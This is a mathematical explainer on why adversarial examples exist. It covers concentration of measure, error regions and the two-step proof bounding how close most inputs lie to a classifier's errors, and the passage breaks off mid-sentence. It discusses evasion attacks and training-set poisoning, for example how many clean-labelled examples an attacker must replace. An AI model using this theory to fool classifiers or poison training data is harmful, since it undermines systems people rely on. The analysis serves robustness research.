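# Why most inputs lie close to a classifier's errors: error regions and the two-step concentration argument

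## Error regions, distance and concentration of measure

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns a label, such as "panda". Engineers usually train one by feeding labelled examples to a program, which adjusts the function until its labels mostly match. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that the classifier gets it wrong. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the example of a network that labels a picture of a panda correctly but mislabels a copy that looks identical to the human eye.

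Concentration of measure is the fact that, in many spaces with many dimensions, any region that holds a fixed share of the probability lies close to almost every point. Since 2018, several research groups have applied this fact to the region where a classifier makes mistakes and concluded that adversarial examples are unavoidable under certain conditions.

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported the finding that called for an explanation. They searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a neural network (a classifier built from layers of simple arithmetic units) label it differently, and found a very small one for every sample they tried, on every network they studied. One network read handwritten digits in 784-pixel images, with brightness from 0 to 1. It mislabelled only 1.64% of its test images and none of its training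 images. Deliberate changes averaging 0.058 per pixel reduced its accuracy on those training images to zero, while larger random noise, of size 0.1 per pixel, caused no errors on them.

A network can classify new images accurately and still have an error close to almost every one of them. To explain this, Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial inputs form a set that has extremely low probability but is spread everywhere, as the rational numbers are among the real numbers. They added that they had no deep understanding of how often such inputs occur. A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributed the errors to the networks' linearity. A linear function adds up the contributions of its inputs, so many tiny changes that push the output in the same direction can change it a lot.

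The explanation from concentration of measure starts with the geometry of the input space and the ordinary mistakes that every classifier makes. The proposal is that a classifier's small share of errors, the 1.64%, explains why an attacker can fool it on nearly every input. If so, the design of the network hardly matters, and no training method can remove the weakness without also removing almost all of the ordinary errors.

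### The error region and the attacker's reach

The definitions below are those of Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*. Inputs arrive at random from a probability distribution μ, and for any set S of inputs, μ(S) is the probability that a random input falls in S. The ground truth, c, is the function that gives each input its correct label. The hypothesis, h, is the trained classifier. The error region is the set of inputs on which h and c disagree:

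E = { x : h(x) ≠ c(x) }.

A classifier's risk is the probability of its error region, ε = μ(E). The digit network misclassified 1.64% of its test images, which is an estimate of its risk.

An error rate gives the size of a classifier's error region but not its position or shape. Two classifiers with a risk of 1% can therefore have very different error regions. One may make all its errors in a single cluster of strange inputs, while the other's errors are scattered through the whole space. This difference does not affect ordinary accuracy, but it may be decisive for an attacker, who cares how far away the nearest error is.

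Saying how far apart two inputs are requires a distance d(x, x′). For images, a common choice is Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared differences between pixels. For strings of symbols, it is often the Hamming distance, the number of coordinates in which two inputs differ. Both are imperfect measures of what people usually mean by closeness, which is that two inputs look alike. An attacker with budget b may replace x with any x′ at a distance of at most b.

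Changing an input in this way at test time, after training has finished, is called an evasion attack. The name suits computer security, where the attacker is a real person with something to hide. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first presented at a conference in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) tried such attacks on programs that detect malicious PDF files and found the programs easy to evade.

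Now let d(x, E) be the distance from x to the nearest point of E. The b-expansion of the error region collects every input within the attacker's reach of an error:

E_b = { x : d(x, E) ≤ b }.

An evasion attack with budget b succeeds on exactly the inputs in E_b. If x lies in E_b, there is an error x′ within distance b (possibly x itself), and the attacker can replace x with x′. If x lies outside E_b, every input within distance b lies outside E, so h labels it correctly and the attack fails. The adversarial risk, the probability that a random input is open to attack, is therefore μ(E_b). When b = 0, it equals the ordinary risk ε.

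Under this definition, an attack's success depends on the correct label of the altered input, not of the original. If an attacker redraws a 3 until it really is an 8 and the classifier answers "8", the attack has failed. An input counts toward μ(E_b) whenever an error exists within distance b of it, whether or not anybody could find that error in practice.

In these terms, the puzzle of 2013 is how fast μ(E_b) rises as b increases when E has a probability of 1% or 2%.

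### An interval and a sphere

Suppose first that inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, all equally likely, and that the classifier errs on the first 1% of them, from 0 to 0.01. An attacker who can move an input by up to 0.1 can reach an error from any input up to 0.11. That puts 11% of inputs within reach of an error, and the other 89% are safe.

The size of the expanded region depends a good deal on how the errors are arranged. If the same 1% is in the middle of the interval, it expands in both directions, to 21%. If it is split into ten equally spaced slivers of 0.1% each, a budget of 0.05 is enough to cover the whole interval. So a classifier on the interval can be quite robust at a risk of 1%, provided its errors are all together at one end.

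High-dimensional spaces are often much less forgiving. Take the surface of a sphere of radius 1 in n-dimensional space, with all points equally likely, and measure the distance between two points by the angle between them in radians. Start with half of the surface, say everything south of the equator, and expand it by 0.1 radians, a little under six degrees. In two dimensions the "sphere" is a circle, and the expanded half covers 1/2 + 0.1/π of it, or about 53%. For more than two dimensions, Aubrun, Jenkinson and Szarek (2024), in *Optimal Constants in Concentration Inequalities on the Sphere*, proved that a half expanded by b covers at least

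1 − ½·exp(−n·b²/2).

At b = 0.1, this gives at least 70% of the surface in 100 dimensions and at least 99.6% in 1,000. In 10,000 dimensions, less than one part in 10²² is left over.

Nearly all of the area of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to its equator. The parallel at latitude θ is the set of points at angle θ north of the equator. For a unit sphere in n-dimensional space, this parallel is a sphere of one dimension fewer with radius cos θ, so its size is proportional to (cos θ)ⁿ⁻². On an ordinary globe, where n = 3, the parallel at 0.1 radians is 99.5% as long as the equator. When n = 1,000, its size is about 0.995⁹⁹⁸ times that of the equator, which is less than 1%. Parallels further north are smaller still, so a hemisphere extended 0.1 radians past the equator covers almost the whole sphere.

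The same thing follows from the coordinates of a random point. Their squares add up to 1, and by symmetry each square averages 1/n, so a typical coordinate has a size of about 1/√n. A point's height above the equator is one of its coordinates, so in 1,000 dimensions it is typically around 0.03. In the lecture notes on measure concentration *Math 710*, Barvinok (2005) states more generally that any function on the sphere that changes no faster than distance will typically differ from its median by only about 1/√n. Height is one such function, and its median is zero.

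The same reasoning applies whichever point we choose as the north pole, so nearly all the area lies near the equator of every axis. This is impossible on a globe, where thin bands around two different equators overlap only in two small patches. In 1,000 dimensions, a band reaching 0.1 radians to either side of an equator holds more than 99% of the surface, so any two such bands share more than 98% of it.

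An isoperimetric inequality identifies the sets of a given probability that grow least when expanded. On the sphere, these sets are round caps, and the hemisphere is the cap with half the area. Any other half of the surface, whether in one piece or a million, therefore covers at least as much as the hemisphere after the same expansion. Gathering the errors into one piece kept 89% of the inputs away from them on the interval, but on the sphere even a hemisphere comes within 0.1 radians of nearly every point.

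### The concentration function

A single function captures this contrast and applies to any space that has a distance and a probability distribution. Take every set S with a probability of at least 1/2, expand each by b, and look for the one that leaves the most probability uncovered. The concentration function α(b) is that largest leftover:

α(b) = 1 − inf { μ(S_b) : μ(S) ≥ 1/2 },

where "inf" stands for the smallest value that μ(S_b) takes or approaches. On the interval the worst set is one half, from 0 to 0.5. Expanded by 0.1 it reaches 0.6, so α(0.1) = 0.4. On the sphere in 1,000 dimensions, the bound of Aubrun and colleagues puts α(0.1) below 0.0034.

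A space is concentrated if α(b) is already tiny when b is small compared with the typical distance between two inputs. Two random points on a high-dimensional sphere lie about 90 degrees apart, or 1.57 radians, so a budget of 0.1 is roughly a sixteenth of the typical distance. On the interval, two random points lie 1/3 apart on average, so the same budget is nearly a third of the typical distance, yet α(0.1) is far larger than on the sphere.

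A space can have many dimensions without being concentrated. For example, inputs in a thousand dimensions might fall into two tight clumps, far apart, each with half of the probability. If S is one of the clumps, a small expansion of S covers none of the other, so α(b) stays at 1/2 until the budget is large enough to reach the other clump. Photographs have many dimensions, one for each colour value of each pixel, but they do not spread evenly over a sphere, so one has to measure whether they are concentrated in the sense of α.

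### Where the idea comes from

The mathematics is a century older than its use on neural networks. Ledoux's lecture slides, *The concentration of measure phenomenon*, trace the first observation of concentration to Émile Borel in 1914. Borel considered the flat slice through the centre of a high-dimensional cube, perpendicular to a long diagonal. Almost all of the cube's volume lies near this slice, relative to the size of the cube. When the cube is centred on the origin, this is a geometric form of the law of large numbers, which says that the average of many independent numbers drawn uniformly from between −1 and 1 is close to zero. In 1919 Paul Lévy found the corresponding fact for high-dimensional spheres, that a gently varying function is almost constant over most of the surface. His argument used the isoperimetric inequality, for which Ledoux credits Erhard Schmidt's work of 1948.

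This remained something of a curiosity for decades. Ledoux places the "real birth" of the subject around 1970, when Vitali Milman used Lévy's inequality to give a new proof of a theorem by Aryeh Dvoretzky. By this theorem, every high-dimensional convex body, even a cube, has slices of much lower dimension that are almost perfect ellipsoids. Milman picked the slice at random. The distance from the centre of the body to its surface is nearly constant in most directions, so most slices are nearly round. Pestov (2001), in *MM-Spaces and Group Actions*, credits three publications with largely shaping the theory: the second edition of Lévy's book (1951), Milman's proof (1971), and a paper by Mikhail Gromov and Milman (1983) that set up a general framework for spaces with a distance and a probability. The dates come from the bibliography of Milman (1988), *The heritage of P. Lévy in geometrical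 functional analysis*.

None of these mathematicians was thinking about classifiers. Concentration was first applied to error regions in 2018. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* (June 2026) still gives the intuition in much the same form, describing most correctly classified inputs as lying close to the boundary of the error region, so that smaller and smaller pushes send them across it. The concentration function is not enough to show this directly, because it concerns sets that hold at least half of the probability, and a useful classifier is wrong less often than that. Mahloujifar and colleagues got from an error region of 1% to nearly the whole space by using concentration twice.

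## The proof in two steps

α covers only sets that hold at least half of the probability, so Mahloujifar and colleagues used it twice. They first showed that half of all inputs lie near an error, then extended the result to nearly all inputs.

Ledoux had already given this argument in a 2001 book on concentration, as the few-line proof of a lemma about arbitrary sets. Mahloujifar and colleagues published their version at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence in 2019. They credit the intuition to earlier results on adversarial examples in three particular spaces, and they added a theorem about error regions that holds in any concentrated space.

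### The theorem

Take a classifier with risk ε and error region E, and split the attacker's budget into two parts, b1 and b2. Let γ be the share of inputs that the attacker can afford to miss. Theorem 3.2 of Mahloujifar and colleagues, with a small correction explained below, has two parts:

1. If ε > α(b1), then μ(E_b1) ≥ 1/2.
2. If, in addition, α(b2) ≤ γ, then μ(E_(b1+b2)) ≥ 1 − γ.

On the sphere in 1,000 dimensions, for instance, α(0.1) is below 0.0034. A risk of 1% exceeds this bound, so b1 = 0.1 is enough for part 1. A further b2 = 0.1 then leaves out less than 0.34% of the inputs.

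The theorem assumes very little about the classifier or the ground truth. The error region and its expansions must have well-defined probabilities, a technical condition that practical problems meet. An upper bound on α is enough for the proof. For example, if α(b1) is known to be at most 0.005, a risk of 1% exceeds it and the proof holds. This is useful in practice because exact formulas for α are rare and upper bounds are common.

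### Step one: from a small region to half the space

The proof of part 1 is by contradiction. Suppose that fewer than half of the inputs lie within b1 of an error, and let S be the set of inputs further than b1 from E. Then S has probability greater than 1/2, so α applies to S even though it does not apply to E.

Expanding S by b1 gives the set S_b1, which has a probability of at least 1 − α(b1) by the definition of α. Since α(b1) is less than ε, this is more than 1 − ε, so the inputs outside S_b1 have a total probability of less than ε. The error region has a probability of ε, so it cannot lie entirely outside S_b1. At least one error x must therefore lie within b1 of some point y in S. This is a contradiction, because S contains only inputs that are further than b1 from every error. The supposition is therefore false, and at least half of the inputs lie within b1 of an error.

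The proof can go through S because distance is symmetric. If a majority of inputs is more than b1 from the error region, then the error region is more than b1 from that majority, so its probability is at most α(b1), the most that can lie that far from any majority.

Mahloujifar and colleagues claim "more than half", which is corrected here to "at least half", all that step two needs. The distance from a point to a set is the smallest value that the individual distances approach, and there may be no point of the set at exactly that distance. An error x can therefore be at distance b1 from S without any y in S being that close. To repair the proof, note that if E_b1 held less than half of the probability, so would the expansion of E by some slightly larger budget, and one can define S with that larger budget instead. Ledoux avoids the problem by counting only points at a distance strictly less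 than b1 as part of the expansion, and then "more than half" is correct.

No condition on the risk weaker than ε > α(b1) would be enough. Among sets of probability at least 1/2, consider the one that grows least when expanded by b, and a classifier that errs on exactly the inputs outside the expanded set. Its risk is α(b), and every input in the original set is at least b away from its errors. (If no set attains the minimum growth, one that comes arbitrarily close can be used instead.) A classifier with risk α(b) can therefore keep half of its inputs safe from any budget smaller than b, but no classifier with a higher risk can keep more than half of them safe from a budget of b.

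On the interval from 0 to 1, for example, α(b) = 0.5 − b for budgets up to 0.5, so a classifier with a risk of 1% meets the condition only when b1 is larger than 0.49. If its errors lie between 0 and 0.01, a budget of 0.49 extends that region exactly to the midpoint.

### Step two: from half to nearly everything

The expanded region E_b1 now holds at least half of the probability, so α applies to it, and expanding it by b2 leaves at most α(b2) of the probability outside. Any input x in this second expansion is within b2 of some point y in E_b1, and y is within b1 of an error, so x is within b1 + b2 of an error. (If no point attains these distances, the distance from x to E is still at most b1 + b2.) The adversarial risk at budget b1 + b2 is therefore at least 1 − α(b2), which is at least 1 − γ.

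The proof uses y only as an intermediate point. An attacker can move directly from x to the nearest error, and that distance may be much shorter than b1 + b2.

In the attacker's budget, b1 depends on the classifier's risk, and b2 depends on the share of inputs that the attacker wants to reach. Reducing the risk from 1% to 0.1% increases b1 but doesn't change b2. The size of the increase depends on how quickly α falls, and it is small in a strongly concentrated space.

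### Why one step is not enough

Some inequalities do cover small sets in a single step, but most of them are weak. Ledoux proves one for any two sets A and B at distance d from each other:

μ(A)·μ(B) ≤ 4·α(d/2).

Let E be the error region, ε = μ(E) the risk, and 1 − μ(E_b) the share of inputs further than b from E. A single-step argument gives 1 − μ(E_b) ≤ 4·α(b/2)/ε. The two-step argument uses half of the distance b for each step and gives 1 − μ(E_b) ≤ α(b/2), provided that ε is larger than α(b/2). At a risk of 1%, the single-step bound is 400 times larger than the two-step bound.

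Sweeney's student thesis, *The Concentration of Measure*, gives a different single-step bound. Suppose that any bounded function that changes no faster than distance exceeds its mean by r or more with probability at most φ(r). Then expanding a region of probability ε by b leaves a probability of at most φ(ε·b) outside. The budget b is multiplied by the risk ε, so for an error region of 1% the attacker needs a hundred times the budget that a bound of φ(b) would require. If φ(r) falls like exp(−c·r²) for some constant c, then getting from 1% to 99% of the inputs takes about 25 times as much budget by this route as by the two steps, even after allowing for the loss in converting φ into a bound on α.

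In spaces where mathematicians know the isoperimetric inequality, it gives a better bound than either method. On the sphere, caps grow least among sets of the same size, so one can expand a cap that covers 1% of the surface and compute how much it then covers. Mahloujifar and colleagues acknowledge that such results have better constants than theirs, but the two-step argument also works in spaces where nobody knows which sets grow least.

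The choice of one half in the definition of α therefore matters less than it seems. *On amenability and groups of measurable maps* (2017) defines a Lévy family as a collection of spaces that become ever more concentrated, meaning that every set whose probability stays above some fixed positive number expands to cover nearly everything. It also gives an equivalent condition, that α(b) tends to zero for every positive b. The two-step argument proves the harder direction of this equivalence.

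### One budget for every classifier, one attack for each

The order in which one chooses things is important here. The space comes first, and it determines α. Next come a risk ε and a tolerated miss rate γ, and these determine how large b1 and b2 must be. Only then does the classifier enter, and it can be any classifier whose risk is at least ε. In symbols, the theorem has the form

for every h with risk at least ε, there is an attack A such that, for at least 1 − γ of the inputs x, A(x) is an error of h at a distance of at most b1 + b2 from x.

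If the error region has no point nearest to the input, the attacker needs slightly more than b1 + b2. The attack is chosen after the classifier and may differ for each one. Retraining moves the error region, so the old attack may stop working, but the theorem guarantees a new attack with the same budget as long as the new classifier's risk is at least ε.

The theorem does not imply that one attack works against all classifiers. Two classifiers may have error regions that do not overlap, and then no single altered input fools both, although each is vulnerable on nearly every input. Nor does the theorem imply that an attacker can add the same pattern of noise to every photograph, because the direction from a vulnerable input to a nearby error may change from one input to the next. The few inputs with no error nearby depend on the classifier, so nobody can list in advance the photographs that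 will be safe.

The proof uses only the classifier's error region E, so the bound does not depend on the classifier's internal design. The same bound would apply to a neural network, a decision tree and a committee of human experts if they had the same risk on the same inputs. But an attacker has to know something about E to choose the right change, and the proof does not show how to learn it.

### Any bad region will do

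The proof never uses the fact that E consists of errors, only that E is a set with a certain probability. Mahloujifar and colleagues note that one can replace E with any "bad" event that depends on the classifier and the ground truth.

The owner of a program that screens files for malware may not mind if it occasionally blocks a harmless file, and an attacker has no use for that kind of error. The bad region is then the set of malicious files that the program lets through. If this set has a probability above α(b1), nearly every file lies within b1 + b2 of a malicious file that gets past the program. Since the set is only part of the error region, b1 may have to be larger than before.

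The bad region can also be the set of inputs to which a classifier gives one label, say "panda". If the probability of this label is larger than α(b1), an attacker can turn nearly any input into one that the classifier calls a panda. This works for any label whose probability exceeds α(b1). Some of the altered inputs may really show what the label says, so the classifier labels those correctly. If there are ten such labels, and for each one at most a share γ of the inputs lie far from its region, then at least a share 1 − 10γ of the inputs lie close to all ten regions.

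Mahloujifar and colleagues also apply the idea to training. Each point of the space is now a whole training set of m independent examples, and the distance between two training sets is the number of examples in which they differ. The bad region consists of the training sets from which a given learning algorithm produces a poor classifier. If this happens by chance with probability δ, an attacker who sees the whole training set can make it happen with probability at least 1 − γ by replacing at most √(m·ln(1/(δγ))) examples, or about 300 out of 10,000 when δ and γ are both 1%. Every replacement has its correct label, so a check for wrong labels would not reveal the attack. Their proof uses an inequality for independent examples that covers small sets directly, so they did not need the two steps.

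### The average distance to an error

So far the budget has been a fixed limit. One can also ask how far an attacker has to move an input on average, if every input must end up as an error. This average is the mean of d(x, E) over all inputs, and it equals

∫₀^∞ (1 − μ(E_z)) dz.

For example, an input at distance 3 from the nearest error lies outside E_z for every z below 3 and inside it for every z from 3 up, so it contributes to the integral over an interval of length 3. Every input likewise contributes its own distance, weighted by its probability.

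The two-step argument bounds the integrand, and it is easiest to split the integral at b1. Below b1, the expansion E_z contains at least E itself, so the share outside is at most 1 − ε. This stretch adds at most (1 − ε)·b1. Beyond b1, write z = b1 + t. Step one showed that E_b1 holds at least half of the probability, so by step two the share outside E_(b1+t) is at most α(t). Adding the two stretches gives

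mean distance to E ≤ (1 − ε)·b1 + ∫₀^∞ α(t) dt,

for any b1 with α(b1) < ε.

Mahloujifar and colleagues prove a more general version as Theorem 3.5. Their attacker wants to raise the error rate only to some target ρ, so he moves only the inputs closest to an error. The integral of α can then stop at any b2 for which α(b2) ≤ 1 − ρ. This helps in an unbounded space, where a few inputs extremely far from everything else can make the full integral infinite. The full integral then gives no finite bound on the mean over all inputs, but the bound for a target of 99% remains finite.

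The bound is not tight. On the interval, with errors from 0 to 0.01, the true mean distance is 0.49, and the formula gives 0.61. The excess comes mainly from the first stretch, where the formula treats almost every input as at least b1 away from an error, although nearly half are closer in this example.

### Where the argument stops

The theorem gives a bound at a given b1 only if ε exceeds α(b1). If the classifier makes no errors, ε is 0 and the theorem gives no bound at any b1. Analyzing attacks on such a classifier requires a different definition and a different argument.

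For any positive ε, a large enough b1 satisfies the condition, because α falls to zero in every space as the budget grows. Ledoux proves this by choosing a ball that contains nearly all of the probability. Any set with a probability of at least 1/2 must intersect the ball, so every point in the ball is within one diameter of the set. But an attacker with a budget that large can turn almost any input into almost any other, so it is trivial that some budget fools the classifier. On the interval, for example, b1 must be almost half the length of the whole space when the risk is 1%. The theorem is therefore interesting only when b1 + b2 is small compared with the typical distance between inputs.

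Separate clusters can prevent this, even if each cluster is highly concentrated. Suppose that the inputs fall into two clusters of equal weight, 10 units apart, and that expanding any half of either cluster by a budget of 1 covers at least 99.9% of that cluster. A classifier errs on 1% of all inputs, and all of its errors are in the left cluster, where they make up 2% of the inputs. With a budget of 2, an attacker can reach an error from at least 99.9% of the left cluster but from none of the right. The adversarial risk therefore rises from 1% to about 50% by a budget of 2 and stays there until the budget reaches 10.

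Because the two clusters are far apart and have equal weight, α(b) for the whole space stays at 1/2 until the budget reaches the gap between them. Step one would therefore require a risk of more than 50%. The left cluster is vulnerable, but the theorem does not show even that.

A small, distant cluster can also keep most inputs far from any error. If 1% of the inputs form such a cluster and the classifier errs on exactly those, the other 99% are safe until the budget spans the gap. Until then α(b) is at least 1%, so a risk of 1% does not satisfy the condition. At a risk of 2%, the errors no longer fit in the small cluster, so some must lie among the other inputs.

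For a given share κ, the separation distance is the greatest distance between two sets that each hold at least κ of the probability. *An axiomatic approach to intrinsic dimension of a dataset* (2007) gives the general result that a family of spaces becomes concentrated if and only if its separation distance shrinks to zero for every κ. The two sets can have inputs between them. On the interval, for example, the first and last tenths are 0.8 apart with inputs everywhere in between, and this is enough to rule out strong concentration.

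Running the argument separately for each class solves the problem of clusters. Let μ_k be the distribution of the inputs whose correct label is k, with its own concentration function α_k, and let ε_k be the classifier's error rate on that class. If ε_k is larger than α_k(b1), the same two steps show that at least 1 − α_k(b2) of the class lies within b1 + b2 of an error. These errors also belong to class k, so an attacker can reach one without changing the input's correct label. If the theorem is applied to all classes together, the nearest error to a picture of a 3 might be a misclassified 8.

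Dohmatob (2018) took this approach in *Limitations of Adversarial Robustness*, assuming that each class's distribution satisfies an inequality that implies concentration. The inequality holds, for example, when the logarithm of the probability density is concave. Under this assumption, an attacker can fool any classifier with high probability once the changes are slightly larger than the natural noise in the problem. Dohmatob illustrated the bounds on simulated data and on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) later derived explicit bounds that depend only on geometric properties of each class's distribution, such as how quickly its tails fall off.

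Working class by class limits the argument, because error rates can differ widely between classes even when the overall risk is low. With two equally common classes and an overall risk of 1%, the classifier may err on 2% of one class and none of the other, as in the two-cluster example. The argument then covers only the first class. It covers nearly all inputs only if every sizeable class is itself concentrated and the classifier makes enough errors in each.

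## How small the change is: Gaussian space, the cube and product spaces

The two-step argument gives a numerical budget only for spaces where someone has computed or bounded α. Mahloujifar and colleagues therefore turned to a large class of spaces in which α falls off like the tail of a bell curve. In these spaces, the change an attacker needs shrinks relative to the input as the dimension grows.

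A normal Lévy family, named after Paul Lévy, is a sequence of spaces of growing dimension n whose concentration functions all satisfy

α(b) ≤ k1·exp(−k2·b²·n),

with the same positive constants k1 and k2 for every n. Distances are on a scale where two typical inputs lie about 1 apart. Since n multiplies b² in the exponent, a space with four times as many dimensions has the same bound on α at half the distance.

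Step one of the proof needs a b1 with α(b1) < ε, where ε is the classifier's risk. Setting the bound equal to ε and solving for b gives √(ln(k1/ε)/(k2·n)), and any b1 above this value will do. Step two needs α(b2) ≤ γ, where γ is the share of inputs that the attacker can afford to miss, and the same calculation gives b2 = √(ln(k1/γ)/(k2·n)). An attacker can therefore reach an error from at least 1 − γ of the inputs with any budget

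b > (√ln(k1/ε) + √ln(k1/γ)) / √(k2·n).

The distance depends on the risk only through the square root of a logarithm, so making a classifier more accurate increases the distance only slightly. With k1 = ½, cutting the risk from 1% to 0.01% makes b1 about 48% larger.

### Why the budget can shrink or grow with n

Mahloujifar and colleagues give the budget as O(1/√n) in some places and O(√n) in others, where O(·) means "at most some constant times". Both are correct because they use different units. The budget above has the form c/√n because typical distances are about 1. For strings of n bits, distance is usually the number of bits that differ, which is about n/2 for two random strings. This number is n times the share of bits that differ, so a budget of c/√n becomes c·√n.

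For the same reason, the exponent in their introduction is −k2·b²/n, while in their definition it is −k2·b²·n. In another common choice of units, each coordinate is a random number with a standard deviation of 1. A typical input then has length √n, and the budget becomes c instead of c/√n, so it does not depend on n. In all of these units the budget is about c/√n of the typical distance, so this is the ratio to compare across spaces.

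### One square root or two

The formula above is a correction. In Theorem 3.7 of their long version, Mahloujifar and colleagues print a smaller budget, with both logarithms under a single root:

√(ln(k1/ε) + ln(k1/γ)) / √(k2·n).

Their proof does not give the single root, because it sets b = b1 + b2 and takes a separate root for each part, as above. It also prints one inequality the wrong way round, with the bound on α above ε where it has to be below. In the AAAI text, Mahloujifar and colleagues state the theorem (numbered 3.6) with the same single root and leave out the proof.

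The smaller budget might still have been enough for some other reason, so it is worth testing on a space where one can compute the answer exactly. Let an input consist of n independent Gaussian numbers, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let the distance be Euclidean. For this space, Talagrand (1994), in *Concentration of Measure and Isoperimetric Inequalities in Product Spaces*, gives the bound

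α(b) ≤ ½·exp(−b²/2).

Dividing distances by √n, the typical length of an input, puts this in the standard form with k1 = k2 = ½.

Suppose a classifier errs exactly when the first coordinate is below −2.326. This error region is a half-space, meaning all the points on one side of a flat boundary, and it holds 1% of the probability. An attacker with budget b can reach it from any input whose first coordinate is at most −2.326 + b. Since 99% of inputs have a first coordinate of at most +2.326, the attacker needs a budget of 4.65 to reach the error region from all of them.

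With ε = γ = 0.01, the printed formula gives 3.96. A change of that size is enough only for inputs whose first coordinate is at most about 1.63. These make up 94.8% of inputs, not the 99% stated in the theorem, so the theorem as printed is false. The sum of the two roots gives 5.59, which is enough for 99.95% of inputs.

The sum of the roots is at most √2 times the single root, so correcting the mistake changes the constant but not how the budget depends on n.

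### The half-space is the defender's best case

The distance 4.65 was calculated for one particular classifier. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which Vladimir Sudakov and Boris Tsirelson proved in the 1970s and Christer Borell proved independently, extends this result to every classifier with the same risk. Among all sets with a given Gaussian probability, half-spaces grow least when expanded. In Talagrand's formulation, if a set has the same probability as the part of a one-dimensional bell curve below a, its expansion by b has at least the probability of the part below a + b. With a = −2.326 and b = 4.65, this means that every classifier with a risk of 1% has an error within 4.65 of at least 99% of the inputs, and no smaller distance works for every such classifier.

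In Gaussian space, an error region with a flat boundary is the safest one possible at a given risk. A more intricate boundary may increase the share of inputs within a given distance of the region, but it cannot reduce that share below what a flat boundary gives. This bears on the older explanation by Goodfellow and colleagues, who attributed adversarial examples to the linearity of neural networks.

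The inequality also gives the exact concentration function. The worst case is a half-space whose boundary passes through the origin, so α(b) is the share of a standard bell curve above b. With this α, each step of the two-step argument needs a distance of 2.326, for a total of 4.65. Splitting the argument into two steps doesn't weaken the bound here, because half-spaces are the slowest-growing sets of their size, and step one expands a half-space of probability 1% into a half-space of probability exactly 1/2, which is the worst case for step two.

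The bound on α therefore accounts for the entire difference between 5.59 and 4.65. At b = 2.326, the bound ½·exp(−b²/2) is 3.3%, while the true tail is 1%. At least in Gaussian space, isoperimetric results have better constants because they use the exact α, not because they avoid the split into two steps.

The bounds on the average distance to an error are not tight. For the half-space with a risk of 1%, the true average is 2.33, but the general formula from the previous section gives 2.70 even with the exact α. The third part of Theorem 3.7, which uses the bound on α, gives 3.40.

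### Compared with the size of an input

How small a budget of 4.65 is depends on the length of a typical input, which is about √n. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and one of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528. If such images were Gaussian, their typical lengths would be 55.4 and 388. The attacker would have to move an input by 8.4% of its length for the smaller images and 1.2% for the larger ones. Two independent inputs lie about √(2n) apart, and the change would be 5.9% and 0.85% of that distance.

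The length grows with n, but the budget stays at 4.65 because whether an input lies in a half-space depends only on its position along one direction, the one perpendicular to the boundary. That position is a single Gaussian number, whose 1% and 99% points are 4.65 apart in any dimension. If the direction runs diagonally through all the coordinates, the attacker can spread the change evenly and move each coordinate by only 4.65/√n, which is 0.012 of a standard deviation at n = 150,528.

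As a classifier becomes more accurate, the distance from most inputs to the nearest error grows, but slowly. The table gives the exact budget for reaching an error from 99% of the inputs, at several levels of risk.

| Risk of the classifier | Budget (standard deviations of one coordinate) | Share of typical length, n = 3,072 | Share of typical length, n = 150,528 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.61 | 6.5% | 0.93% |
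| 1% | 4.65 | 8.4% | 1.2% |
| 0.1% | 5.42 | 9.8% | 1.4% |
| one in a million | 7.08 | 12.8% | 1.8% |
| one in a billion | 8.32 | 15.0% | 2.1% |

Reducing the error rate from one input in ten to one in a billion only slightly more than doubles the distance. These figures are for Gaussian inputs, however. A picture drawn from this distribution would look like television static, so applying the percentages to photographs would require further evidence.

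### How rare errors would have to be

We can also fix the distance and calculate how low the risk must be. Suppose a designer wants at least half of the inputs to be more than 10% of the typical length away from any error. This is a modest aim, since the other half may be closer. By step one with the exact α, the risk must be no greater than the share of a bell curve above 0.1·√n.

At n = 3,072, this is the tail beyond 5.54 standard deviations, so the risk can be at most about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸, or one error in 67 million inputs. Confirming a risk this low with 95% confidence would take about 200 million test inputs without a mistake. At n = 150,528, the tail begins at 38.8 standard deviations and the risk can be at most about 10⁻³²⁹, which no test could distinguish from zero.

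Apart from a slowly varying factor, the permitted risk falls like exp(−n/200), so adding about 460 dimensions divides it by ten. Mahloujifar and colleagues conclude more generally that, for normal Lévy families, the budget that covers almost all inputs shrinks to nothing relative to the typical distance unless the risk falls exponentially with n. A designer can therefore escape the argument in these spaces only with such an exponentially falling error rate, or with no errors at all.

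### Strings of independent symbols

Many inputs are not points in Euclidean space. A program that screens files, for example, may describe each file by a list of yes-or-no features. The natural measure of change is then the Hamming distance, the number of features the attacker alters. If the coordinates are independent, the inputs form a product space. The coordinates can be bits, letters or whole images, and each may have its own distribution.

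Talagrand proved a bound that covers every product space. If A is a set with probability P(A), the share of inputs that differ from every member of A in at least k of the n coordinates is at most

exp(−k²/n) / P(A).

His proof bounds the average of exp(t·f(x)), where f(x) is the Hamming distance from x to A and t is a positive number to be chosen later. It builds up the space one coordinate at a time. To get from an input into A, one can either keep the last coordinate and find a member of A that shares it, or change the last coordinate, which adds 1 to the distance, and find a member of A with any last coordinate. Using whichever option gives the smaller bound for each value of the last coordinate, Talagrand showed that every added coordinate multiplies his bound on the average by ½ + (eᵗ + e⁻ᵗ)/4, which is at most exp(t²/4). The average is therefore at most exp(n·t²/4)/P(A).

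If a share p of the inputs is at distance k or more, they contribute at least p·exp(t·k) to the average, so p is at most exp(n·t²/4 − t·k)/P(A). This is smallest at t = 2k/n, which gives the bound exp(−k²/n)/P(A).

(Mathematicians usually mean something else by "Talagrand's inequality". *Talagrand's mathematical journey to the Abel Prize 2024* (2024) notes that the name commonly refers to his Theorem 4.1.1, a result for product spaces with a different measure of distance.)

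For strings of n = 10,000 fair, independent bits, Talagrand's bound gives α(b) ≤ 2·exp(−b²/n) when the set has probability at least 1/2. With ε and γ at 1% as before, each of the two steps takes √(10,000·ln 200), or about 230 flips, for a total of about 460.

But this bound also applies directly to small sets, so one can skip the first step and start from the error region itself. The share of inputs out of reach is at most exp(−b²/n)/ε, and this is at most γ once

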